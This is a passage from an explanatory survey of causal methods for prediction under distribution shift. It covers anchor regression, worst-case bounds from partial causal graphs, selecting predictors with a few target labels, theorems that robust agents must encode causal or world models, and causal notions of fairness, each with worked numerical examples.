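They mention two such settings themselves. In one, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate, but models whose inputs grouped those measurements into clinical concepts stayed accurate. This result supports using stable quantities as inputs, whether or not they cause the outcome.

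The other setting is a model for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. In the training records, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients because hospitals sent them directly to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would recommend home treatment for patients whose survival had depended on intensive care. Selecting causal inputs would not solve the problem, since asthma plausibly affects the risk of death. The developer needs to estimate what would happen to these patients at home, which requires a causal model of the treatment as well as the disease.

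## What helps when causal knowledge is partial or the shift is limited?

A developer who has reason to distrust an input rarely knows the whole causal graph, and few real shifts are as extreme as the worst-case theorem for causal predictors allows. The developer can still prepare for shifts up to a chosen size, calculate the largest error that an incomplete graph permits, or use a few labelled cases from the target environment to choose between candidate predictors.

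### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method for linear models that guards against shifts of limited size. An *anchor* is a variable that marks how the training data differ and that no other variable in the model affects, such as the hospital or the year. With environments as the anchor, the error Y − bX of a predictor with coefficients b splits into two parts: its average in each environment, and each case's deviation from that average. After centring the variables at zero, anchor regression chooses b to minimise

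(mean squared deviation within environments) + γ × (mean squared environment average).

When γ is 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares, a form of ERM. When γ is 0, the method ignores differences between the environments' averages. As γ goes to infinity, the method makes the average error in every environment as close to zero as possible. This limit is *instrumental variables* regression, an older technique that recovers the causal effect if the anchor influences the outcome only through the inputs.

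The paper's worked example can be read as a story about exercise X, fitness Y and hidden general health H:

- X := A + H + U_X
- Y := X + 2H + U_Y

Here A is +1 at clinics that promote exercise and −1 at an equal number that do not. H and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a new clinic shifts exercise by t, a predictor bX has an expected squared error of

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)².

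The anchor objective is the same expression with γ in place of t², so minimising it gives the lowest worst-case error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| γ | b | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

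With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts of up to √5 ≈ 2.2, and the predictor has lower error than the causal one does until t reaches about 3.5.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the method protects against shifts in the directions in which the training environments differ, up to about √γ times the size of those differences. If the training clinics differ only in how much people exercise, no value of γ protects against a change in general health.

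The anchor may also affect the outcome or a hidden confounder directly. The coefficients then lose their causal meaning, but the guarantee still holds. In the earlier simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a hidden confounder averaged −2 and 2 in the training environments and 4 in a new one. Anchor regression with γ = 4 gives a slope of −3.0, which is further from the true effect of +1 than ERM's slope. Yet its expected error in the new environment is 27.9, compared with 37.6 for ERM and 69.0 for the true effect. If the shift doesn't occur and the confounder averages 0, anchor regression is less accurate than ERM, with an expected error of 17.9 compared with 7.2.

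*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real data, using records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The anchor was the database each patient came from, and the study extended the method to boosted trees, which the theorem does not cover. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With boosted trees, the penalty reduced squared error by about 1% in four of the unseen databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital, the database least like the rest.

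Those gains are small, though they look larger when measured by the number of local patients needed to match them. For some databases, a model trained only on local data needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the same model without the penalty. The gains also depend on choosing γ well. Choosing it by testing on each training database in turn, after training on the others, typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals.

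### Bounding the error when the graph leaves it open

Anchor regression needs no causal graph. Even when developers have a graph that marks which mechanisms may differ in the target environment, it may not determine the target risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to calculate the highest risk consistent with the graph and the source data.

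Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a laboratory test is correct for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Staff at one hospital record a symptom for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. According to the graph, a second hospital may record the symptom differently, but everything else is the same.

| Rule for diagnosing the disease | Error at the first hospital | Highest possible error at the second |
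|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 20% | 20% |
| Symptom recorded | 10% | 100% |
| Test positive and symptom recorded | 9.8% | 44% |

The combined rule does worst if staff at the second hospital record the symptom for every healthy patient and no ill one. It then misses all the ill patients, who are 30% of the total, and wrongly flags the healthy patients with a positive test, who are another 14%. Using the test alone gives the lowest worst-case error of any rule based on the test and the symptom. But a little knowledge about the size of the shift can make the combined rule the better choice. If staff at the second hospital are known to record the symptom for at least 60% of ill patients and at most 30% of healthy ones, the combined rule errs on at most 19.8% of patients.

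Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that an optimisation finds the tightest such bound whenever the variables have finitely many values. For example, if a yes-or-no outcome has one yes-or-no cause, hidden influences can only select one of four responses: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. The optimisation searches over the probabilities of these responses, keeping only those that reproduce the source data and that agree across environments wherever the graph shows a shared mechanism.

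For larger problems, the method searches with neural networks, and a search that stops short of the true maximum gives a bound that is too low. This seems to have happened in the paper's two-variable example. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in about 11% of cases in the first source and 6% in the second, and the reported worst case is 18%. However, the graph allows a hidden common cause to account for the entire relation between X and Y. The target shares Y's mechanism with the first source, where Y is 1 in 23% of cases, and X's mechanism with the second, where X is 1 in 14%. The classifier is wrong whenever X and Y agree, which at those rates can happen in up to 91% of cases.

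Developers can use the same search to train a predictor. They start with any classifier, then repeatedly find the environment where it does worst, generate data from that environment, and retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error over all the environments generated so far. On a version of the coloured digits, the first generated environment linked green to one label, and the classifier learned to use colour. The next environment reversed the link, after which the classifier relied on shape.

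Jalaldoust and colleagues' method had a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible, compared with estimates of 95% for ERM, 90% for a robust method that minimises the highest risk among the training environments, and 65% for IRM. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method received the graph, which identified colour as the unreliable feature.

### Letting a few labelled cases decide

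A worst-case bound covers every target environment that the graph allows, but a hospital only needs the model to work in its own environment. Kostin and colleagues study how many labelled cases a developer needs from that hospital to choose among several sets of inputs that might each be invariant.

In the skin-cancer example described earlier, the developer may not know whether the mechanism of one symptom has shifted. The candidate input sets are then the two causes alone, the causes with that symptom, and all four inputs. Candidates can also come from invariance tests. If two source environments differ only in one of the causes, eight subsets of the inputs pass the test. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the input common to all eight, which is that cause, and a predictor built on it alone fails badly if the other cause shifts. The best stable set is among the eight, so it is better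 to keep them all and use target data to choose among them.

The danger is *negative transfer*, which means that using the source data produces a worse predictor than training on the target cases alone. The procedure guards against this before it makes its choice. The developer trains one linear predictor per candidate set on the source data, splits the labelled target cases into two halves, and proceeds as follows:

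1. **Guard.** Fit a regression on all the inputs using one half of the target cases. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this regression's by more than its own sampling error could explain. If no candidate is left, use the regression.
2. **Aggregate and refine.** On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into an aggregate, for example a weighted average that favours those with lower errors. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the aggregate, and repeat with the rest. If a round discards nothing, use the aggregate. If it would discard everything, use the candidate closest to the aggregate.

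The guarantee concerns *excess risk*, the amount by which a predictor's target risk exceeds that of the best linear predictor. With n labelled target cases and d inputs, and with probability at least 1 − α,

excess risk ≤ the smaller of C(d + ln(1/α))/n and ε + Δ + 3r.

- C is a constant, and the term containing it is the usual rate for a regression trained on target cases alone, so the guarantee rules out serious negative transfer.
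- ε is the excess risk of the best candidate.
- Δ is the largest gap in risk between the best candidate and any other that n cases are too few to rule out.
- r is the error from having limited source data, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(source cases).

If the best candidate is nearly optimal and source data are plentiful, Δ falls to zero once the smallest gap, or *risk margin*, exceeds about (ln K)/n, where K is the number of candidates that survive the guard and n is the number of target cases. If K is 16 and the risk margin is 0.05, the developer needs ln 16/0.05 ≈ 55 target cases, ignoring constants.

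Naive selection picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the target cases. With K candidates and n target cases, its guarantee improves only at the rate √((ln K)/n), so the same margin of 0.05 with 16 candidates requires ln 16/0.05² ≈ 1,100 cases. These numbers are only a rough guide to scale, because they omit constants that may be large and naive selection can do better than its guarantee.

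Averaging makes the faster rate possible. For two predictors f and g under squared error,

R((f + g)/2) = (R(f) + R(g))/2 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²]/4.

If two candidates have similar risks but make different predictions, their average does better than either. If they make nearly the same predictions, it matters little which one the developer uses.

No method can do much better. Kostin and colleagues consider two candidates, with Δ now denoting the gap between them. They prove that with unlimited source data but fewer than about 1/Δ target cases, every method has some fixed chance of an excess risk of at least Δ/8 on some problem. A method that must pick one of the two has a fixed chance of picking the worse. The 1/Δ scale makes sense because, if two sets of predictions typically differ by √0.05 ≈ 0.22 and the noise has variance 1, it takes about 20 cases to bring the standard error of an average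 down to 0.22. The upper and lower bounds match when there are few candidates, but it is unknown whether the factor ln K is necessary.

Large shifts make the choice of inputs easier. In the skin-cancer example, the stable set (both causes and the stable symptom) beats all four inputs by 0.08 at a shift of t = 1.5 and by 0.83 at t = 3. In simulations, the procedure used all the inputs when the shift was small and the stable set when it was large. At intermediate shifts, four labelled cases were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and longer candidate lists increased the error. Using eight cases reduced the error considerably.

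### Tests on real data, and the limits of the theory

Only one of the three real-data tests used candidates that had passed an invariance test. Its data came from a light tunnel, a laboratory apparatus whose causal structure is known, with 10,000 measurements from each of three source environments. In a new environment with a strong shift, the model trained on pooled source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few target cases, and it gained an advantage over naive selection as the number of cases grew.

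In another test, on images from the same apparatus, the candidates were 21 predictors trained with ERM, IRM or robust training on different combinations of source environments. When trained on all the sources, the three methods gave similar predictors, each with a high error. The selection procedure did about as well as the best candidate when there were few labels and approached the target-only predictor as the number of labels grew, while naive selection led to negative transfer. In the remaining test, on gene activity, no subset passed the invariance test, so the candidates were all 512 subsets of nine genes. That test therefore evaluated the selection procedure but not the value of causal knowledge.

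The theory covers linear predictors and bounded data, and it requires a minimum number of target cases, on the order of d ln d, however large the margins are. The developer has to set two constants, and the experiments used a rule of thumb that does not ensure the theorem's conditions. The candidate list may contain no good predictor if it comes from a faulty graph or from tests distorted by hidden confounders.

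Even perfect causal knowledge may not shorten the list of candidate subsets. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which every input is an effect of the outcome, all of them may shift, and every subset is the best choice for some target environment. Ten inputs then give 1,024 candidates, which raises the number of cases needed from 55 to about 139. On the same rough scale, an ordinary regression on ten inputs that ignores the source data needs about 200 cases to reach an excess risk of 0.05, so most of the advantage of using the source data is lost.

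### Causal knowledge or more labels?

Developers can also use labels from the target population without any causal analysis. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on one US state and tested them on another, for 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. They wrote each person's record as text, converted it to a list of numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled records from the new state, using 32 others to choose the settings.

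For predicting who had public health insurance, the extra training raised the score, which gives both outcomes equal weight, by 1.2 points on average. The gain was 5.4 points across the 500 pairs of states with the strongest concept shift. Labels should help most there because they contain the information about P(Y | X) that unlabelled records lack. Zeng and colleagues did not compare this training with invariance methods, which need several training environments, so the result shows that a few labels are useful but not that they are better than a causal graph.

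The intensive-care study measured how the value of outside data changes as a hospital collects its own. With very few local patients, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model, for example by choosing coefficients b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢb)² + a‖b − b_outside‖²,

where the sum runs over local patients and the number a controls how strongly b stays near the outside model's coefficients. With enough local patients, it should ignore the outside data. For most of the large adult databases, the outside data were worth between 1,500 and 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000. For the children's hospital, they were worth only about 100 patients on two of the four tasks. Most of this value comes from the data themselves, since the anchor penalty changed the error by only a few per cent.

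The number of inputs also affects how much target data is needed to beat the stable predictor. In the skin-cancer example, the best stable predictor has an error of 1/2, and the best possible predictor for the target 1/3. A regression trained only on n target patients has to estimate five coefficients, including the intercept, and its expected error is roughly (1/3)(1 + 5/n). This falls below the stable predictor's error at about ten patients, or a few more in practice, because the approximation is optimistic for such small samples. With 150 inputs, a typical number in the intensive-care models, the same calculation gives about 300 patients.

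Causal knowledge is therefore most likely to be worth the effort when labels are scarce, the inputs are numerous and the shift is large. This holds only if the mechanism behind the outcome has stayed the same and the developer can narrow down which other mechanisms have changed. If the outcome's own mechanism has changed, every candidate predictor may be wrong, and the hospital needs labels. If the shift is small, a predictor that uses all the inputs is usually better, and drawing a causal graph is wasted effort.

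What helps may depend mainly on how soon outcomes arrive. A hospital that predicts creatinine a day ahead can start checking its model the next day, but a clinic that adopts the model for severe dementia has to wait two years for its first labels. Until then, the clinic's best protection is knowing that its doctors prescribe donepezil earlier.

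## Must a system that adapts to many changes have learned a causal model?

Earlier sections examined how far causal knowledge helps a predictor in new environments. Richens and Everitt argue in the opposite direction, proving that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the choices of a system that copes well with many changes. If the proof covers the systems people want to build, those systems cannot be robust without causal knowledge.

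A well-known precursor of this idea is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often cite it as proof that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, but it proves something weaker, because a controller that takes the same action in every situation can count as a "model" under its definition.

### Three theorems

In Richens and Everitt's setting, a system receives some information about a case and makes one decision. It then gets a utility U, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is the predicted outcome and the utility is minus the loss. A *policy* is a rule that turns information into decisions, and a system's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not using the best policy for its environment:

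regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | the system's policy].

A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, written do(V = f(V)). Setting everyone's blood pressure to 120 is a local intervention, and so is raising it by 10. A *mixture* applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. These changes are well defined for any causal graph, so the theorems can require a system to adapt to them without assuming a particular graph.

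The first two theorems hold for almost all problems in which the decision does not affect the environment and the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed.

1. **Optimal policies.** If a system has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect its utility, including those that do so only through the information it receives.
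2. **Near-optimal policies.** If its regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(v | parents) − P(v | parents)| ≤ γ(δ) for every variable. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.
3. **The converse.** Anyone with a causal model that includes all common causes can calculate the best policy for every such shift, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret is at most proportional to ε.

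### Reading a probability off a choice

The clinic's records could not show whether bad sleep causes depression or depression causes bad sleep. Suppose a system at the clinic decides whether to refer patients to a specialist, without any information about individual patients. A referral scores 2 if the patient is depressed and −3 if not, and no referral scores 0, so referring is better when more than 60% of patients are depressed.

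An observer wants to know p, the share of patients who would be depressed if everyone slept well. The observer describes an imaginary branch to the system. A share q of its patients come from a population where an intervention has given everyone good sleep, and the rest come from one where an intervention has made everyone depressed. The system knows q but not which population a patient comes from. The expected score of a referral is

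q[2p − 3(1 − p)] + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 5q(1 − p).

When q is small, an optimal system refers everyone. It stops at the value q* where this expression reaches zero. The observer finds q* by trying different values of q, then solves for p:

p = 1 − 2/(5q*).

As before, p is 20% if bad sleep causes depression, which puts the switch at 0.5, and 50% if depression causes bad sleep, which puts it at 0.8. The observer can therefore tell which causes which from yes-or-no decisions, without seeing anyone's sleep or mood.

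A system with some regret may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate.

| Regret allowed | Switch and estimate of p if sleep causes depression | Switch and estimate of p if depression causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5; 20% | 0.8; 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.55; 11% to 27% | 0.72 to 0.88; 44% to 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.625; 0% to 36% | 0.6 to 1; 33% to 60% |

With a regret of up to 0.2, the observer can still tell which story is true. With a regret of up to 0.5, a switch at 0.61 would fit both stories, so the observer could no longer determine the direction from this series of questions.

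For larger problems, the proof fixes every variable except one and works out that variable's distribution in much the same way. If changing the fixed value of a second variable alters this distribution, the graph has an arrow from the second variable to the first. The proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes. It fails only in finely balanced cases, such as when a cause changes the spread of an outcome but the decision depends only on the outcome's average.

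Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and a yes-or-no decision. Their simulated agents picked at random between the two decisions whenever both were within the allowed regret. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the agents' choices were calculated from the true model, the simulation shows that the recovery method tolerates regret, but not whether training would produce such agents.

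### How demanding are the conditions?

The system in these theorems receives a description of the shift that has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment, and who must make good decisions there without trial and error. Real systems seldom get such a description, but this does not weaken the result. A system that adapts without the description could also be given it and ignore it, so adapting without it requires at least as much knowledge as adapting with it.

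The range of shifts is a much stronger condition. The system must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it never observes, and must also perform well when some of its inputs are withheld. Mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables, so the system must do well in every possible environment. No benchmark tests anything close to this range. Each TableShift task, for example, tests models on one kind of shift and gives them no information about what has changed. The finding that causal inputs give no advantage on such tasks is therefore compatible with the theorems.

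Low regret is also a stricter standard than stable accuracy. In the earlier linear example, the predictor using only the cause X₁ had the same error in every environment, but its regret was 0.9 where Y's effect on X₂ was three times as strong as in training. The theorems apply to systems that adjust to each new environment almost as well as possible. They do not imply that an invariant predictor contains a causal model, since it may rest on a single relation that someone has good reason to trust.

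Much of the result follows directly from these conditions, because a system cannot choose well for a population after someone has restored their sleep without some knowledge of what restoring sleep does. Surprisingly, an observer can recover a great deal from the system's decisions alone, including causal relations between variables that the system never sees.

A system that is robust to fewer shifts may need to know much less. If the clinic's system only had to work in a town where everyone sleeps well, it could refuse every referral. That would be right whether 20% or 50% of patients there were depressed, so the system would not need to know the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not establish how much.

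The theorems also leave out systems whose decisions change the environment in ways that affect their utility. They cover most classification and regression tasks, but not a robot's choice of movement or a doctor's choice of treatment. Richens and Everitt made this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that it can be removed.

### Agents that act over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A *world model* is an approximation of these probabilities. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals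 in its longest sequence.

Suppose the agent reaches every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If the agent never acts at random, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens 20% of the time, the error is at most 6 percentage points for an agent with δ = 10% and n = 101, and at most 0.6 points if n = 10,001. Errors for rare transitions can still be large relative to their probability, so the agent may have learned little about them.

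The proof again finds the point where a choice switches. For example, suppose a robot will try a door handle 100 times, and the handle works 20% of the time. The robot's first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. The best bet changes when r reaches 20, the median number of successes, so an observer who varies r can infer the handle's 20% success rate.

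Short-sighted agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy gives no useful bounds on any transition probability. To open the door in one step, the robot only has to know that turning the handle is more likely to work than pushing, not how often either works.

One experiment used agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

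A world model in this sense contains less causal information than the model in the 2024 theorems. It gives the effects of the agent's actions but generally does not determine how two parts of the same state affect each other. An agent that knows the probability of each combination of sleep and mood after each treatment could plan perfectly without knowing whether sleep affects mood. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

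### Are the goals too convenient?

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses its first action by coin flip always does at least half as well as the best agent on an either-or bet, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must master.

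The same paper identifies a weakness in the goals. After the first action, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually return to the right state and try the right action again. The only reasoning it needs is calculating which bet is more likely to succeed. Moving at random works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if delay were penalized. The goals therefore come close to directly testing whether the agent knows the transition probabilities.

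Another limitation of the extension to partly observed worlds is that its goals refer to the true states, even if the agent cannot see them, so the agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent that always receives the same observation would have nothing to predict.

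In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) also find this class of goals unnatural. They consider an agent whose only objective is to collect as much reward as possible, in a world that an observer initially knows nothing about. If the world has N states and the agent has M actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly N log₂ M bits of information about the world. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the world requires 1,900 separate probabilities. Being optimal at one task therefore implies only a very partial model of the world.

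Partial models can still be accurate where they apply. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent plans well over many steps with a limited set of actions, its policy encodes an accurate model of what those actions do. The theorem does not cover other actions.

### Bets under uncertainty

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves "selection theorems", which show that doing well on a family of tasks requires certain internal distinctions. The theorems assume only low *average* regret over those tasks, and they allow random choices and incomplete observations. Each task is a bet on whether a particular observation will follow a sequence of actions.

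Suppose the event has probability p, and let m = |p − ½| be its distance from a coin flip. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret as a share of the best achievable success rate is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For an event with 80% probability, this is 0.75w. An agent with an average regret of 3% on such bets therefore makes the worse bet only 4% of the time. Bets on events with probabilities close to 50% reveal little, because making the worse bet adds almost no regret.

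This calculation also shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose two patients report the same symptoms today, but because of their histories, one has an 80% chance of relapse and the other a 20% chance. An agent that stores the same thing for both patients must make the same bet on both, so its average regret over the pair is 37.5%. If its average regret on a set of such pairs is 3%, it can store the same thing for both patients in at most 8% of the pairs.

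Even when an agent bets perfectly, an even bet shows only whether p is above or below 50%. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the best bets are identical but the probabilities differ. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance reveals p, just as varying the mixture did for the clinic's system. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error (the root mean square) is at most 5 percentage points if the agent has no regret, and at most 15 points if its average regret is 1%.

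When the agent observes the full state and its choice of action counts as an intervention, the theorems let us recover the effects of its actions, but generally not counterfactuals. The knowledge an agent needs also depends on the test tasks, because no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions those tasks never reward.

### What "learned" means

When Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned a causal model", their precise claim is that its policy is *informationally equivalent* to one. A complete record of what the agent would do under each shift is enough to answer any question that could be answered with the causal model. The clinic's system might store only the rule "refer if q is below 0.5". An observer who knows the scoring can calculate from this rule that 20% of good sleepers would be depressed, but the system may be unable to do that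 calculation or use the result.

Richens and colleagues (2025) claim that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, or say what the agent knows in a deeper sense. Recovering a model from behaviour can also miss knowledge, since an agent with an excellent model might plan badly. They show that their method recovers the agent's own model of the world, accurate or not, if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, but this already assumes that the agent has one.

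Interpretability researchers look for stronger evidence inside a network. They change a pattern of activity that seems to represent some feature of the world and check whether the network then behaves as if that feature had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because requiring sensible behaviour under such interventions is close to assuming a causal model. Nayebi's result on memory also concerns the agent's internals, but it requires only that memory distinguish certain histories. An agent that stores every observation meets this requirement without organising them into a model.

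Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models learned in training might explain why some systems can do tasks they were never trained on. This explanation requires the system itself to be able to use its causal model for a new purpose, but their theorems show only that somebody could use the model that way.

Even the weaker meaning limits what training can achieve. If an algorithm could turn a data set into near-optimal policies for all these shifts, the observer could calculate a causal model from those policies. The data and the algorithm's built-in assumptions must therefore together determine that model. The clinic's old records fit both causal directions, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts from those records alone. The unlabelled records from the new town would help if the clinic knew that the factory closure had directly affected only mood, because an increase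 in bad sleep would then show that mood affects sleep.

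## Can causal models reconcile accuracy with fairness, privacy and explanation?

Accuracy in new environments is only one of the things people want from a trustworthy system. Binkyte and colleagues argue that its other goals need causal knowledge too, because each one requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under some change:

- **Fairness:** a person's protected attribute, such as age or race, changes.
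- **Privacy:** one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- **Robustness:** the environment changes.
- **Explanation:** irrelevant inputs change. When relevant inputs change, the output should respond in a predictable way.

Maximizing accuracy on the training distribution can conflict with fairness, because any input that helps prediction improves accuracy. If a patient's insurance type reflects their age and also predicts whether they return to hospital, the most accurate model will use it, even though fairness may require ignoring it. Forcing predictions to be unrelated to age would prevent this, but would also discard the real effects of age on health. With a causal graph, a developer can block some of the paths from age to the outcome and leave others open, which Binkyte and colleagues call *selective invariance*.

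### A simulated hospital

They illustrate the argument with 6,000 simulated patients at three hospitals. The task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and the graph has these paths:

- age group → laboratory result → readmission
- age group → insurance type → readmission
- age group → readmission
- hospital → readmission
- hospital → image artefact

Binkyte and colleagues treat the path through the laboratory result as legitimate and the other two paths from age as unfair. Unlike the artefact, the hospitals' policies do affect readmission. The researchers compared five methods.

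| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Uses age, laboratory result, insurance and artefact |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all four inputs |
| Fairness penalty | Omits age and penalises differences in average prediction between age groups |
| Partial causal | Omits age, varies insurance artificially and trains on extra simulated hospitals |
| Explicit causal | Uses only the laboratory result and the hospital |

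The explicit causal model was the most accurate. Its predictions also changed least when insurance type was switched, revealed least about a patient's insurance to an attacker, and depended most on the legitimate inputs. When the third hospital was held out of training, the partial causal method did best there. That hospital's policy affects readmission directly, and no method could learn its effect from the other two hospitals' data.

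Some of these advantages were guaranteed, since a model that never receives a patient's insurance type cannot respond to it, and the explanation score was perfect by construction. The higher accuracy is more surprising, because age and insurance both affect readmission in the simulation, and dropping useful inputs should not improve accuracy when there is enough data. The most likely reason is that only the explicit causal model had data on which hospital each patient attended. Fairness and privacy also never conflicted, because both required the model to ignore insurance.

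Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a single causal model to illustrate their claim and that some conflicts between goals may have no solution. A causal graph helps more with some goals than with others.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if its output would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to a different group. For someone with inputs x and protected attribute a, and for any other value a′,

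P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same person would have received if an intervention had set A to a′. Everything that A affects may change, while everything else about the person stays the same.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let A be 1 for the half of drivers in that group and 0 for the rest, and let aggressiveness U have mean 0 and variance 1:

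- liking for red: X := A + U
- accident costs in dollars: Y := 500 + 100U

If the insurer leaves race out, its best linear prediction is 500 + 80(X − 0.5). It then charges a driver of average aggressiveness $540 in the group that likes red and $460 in the other. If the insurer includes race, it can calculate U as X − A and predict 500 + 100(X − A), so average drivers in both groups pay $500. Leaving race out makes the prices less fair and also less accurate, since the prediction with race is exact and the one without it has a typical error of about $45.

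More generally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Sometimes the attribute affects every recorded input, as when race and sex affect law applicants' grades and test scores. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) describes one solution, which is to assume a deterministic model with hidden variables and predict from the hidden variables alone.

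Fairness did not reduce accuracy in the insurance example because race had no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues also consider a lender in a world where prejudiced employers turn some people away, and people without jobs default more often. Race then affects default, so a counterfactually fair predictor cannot use some of the information that would improve its accuracy.

### When a fair rule becomes a lottery

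Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, show that requiring causal fairness can lead to much worse decisions. In their main example, a college sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects schooling, which affects both test scores and preparation for college. They prove that a counterfactually fair college in this example must admit every applicant with the same probability.

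To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. If this person's race had been different, their schooling would have differed too, and they might have had any test score. The fairness rule requires their actual chance to equal the average chance over all possible scores in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same highest chance. Applying the rule in the other direction gives everyone in the first group the same chance.

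To see the downside of this, suppose 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would graduate if admitted, and the college has 500 places for 1,000 applicants.

| Group and score | Applicants | Admitted by lottery | Admitted by another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, high | 300 | 150 | 240 |
| Advantaged, low | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged, high | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Disadvantaged, low | 300 | 150 | 60 |
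| Expected graduates | | 300 | 376 |

The second rule produces more graduates and admits more disadvantaged students (260 instead of 250). Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is typical. For almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual fairness or one of several related rules, there is another feasible policy that every decision maker who values graduation and does not object to diversity would prefer.

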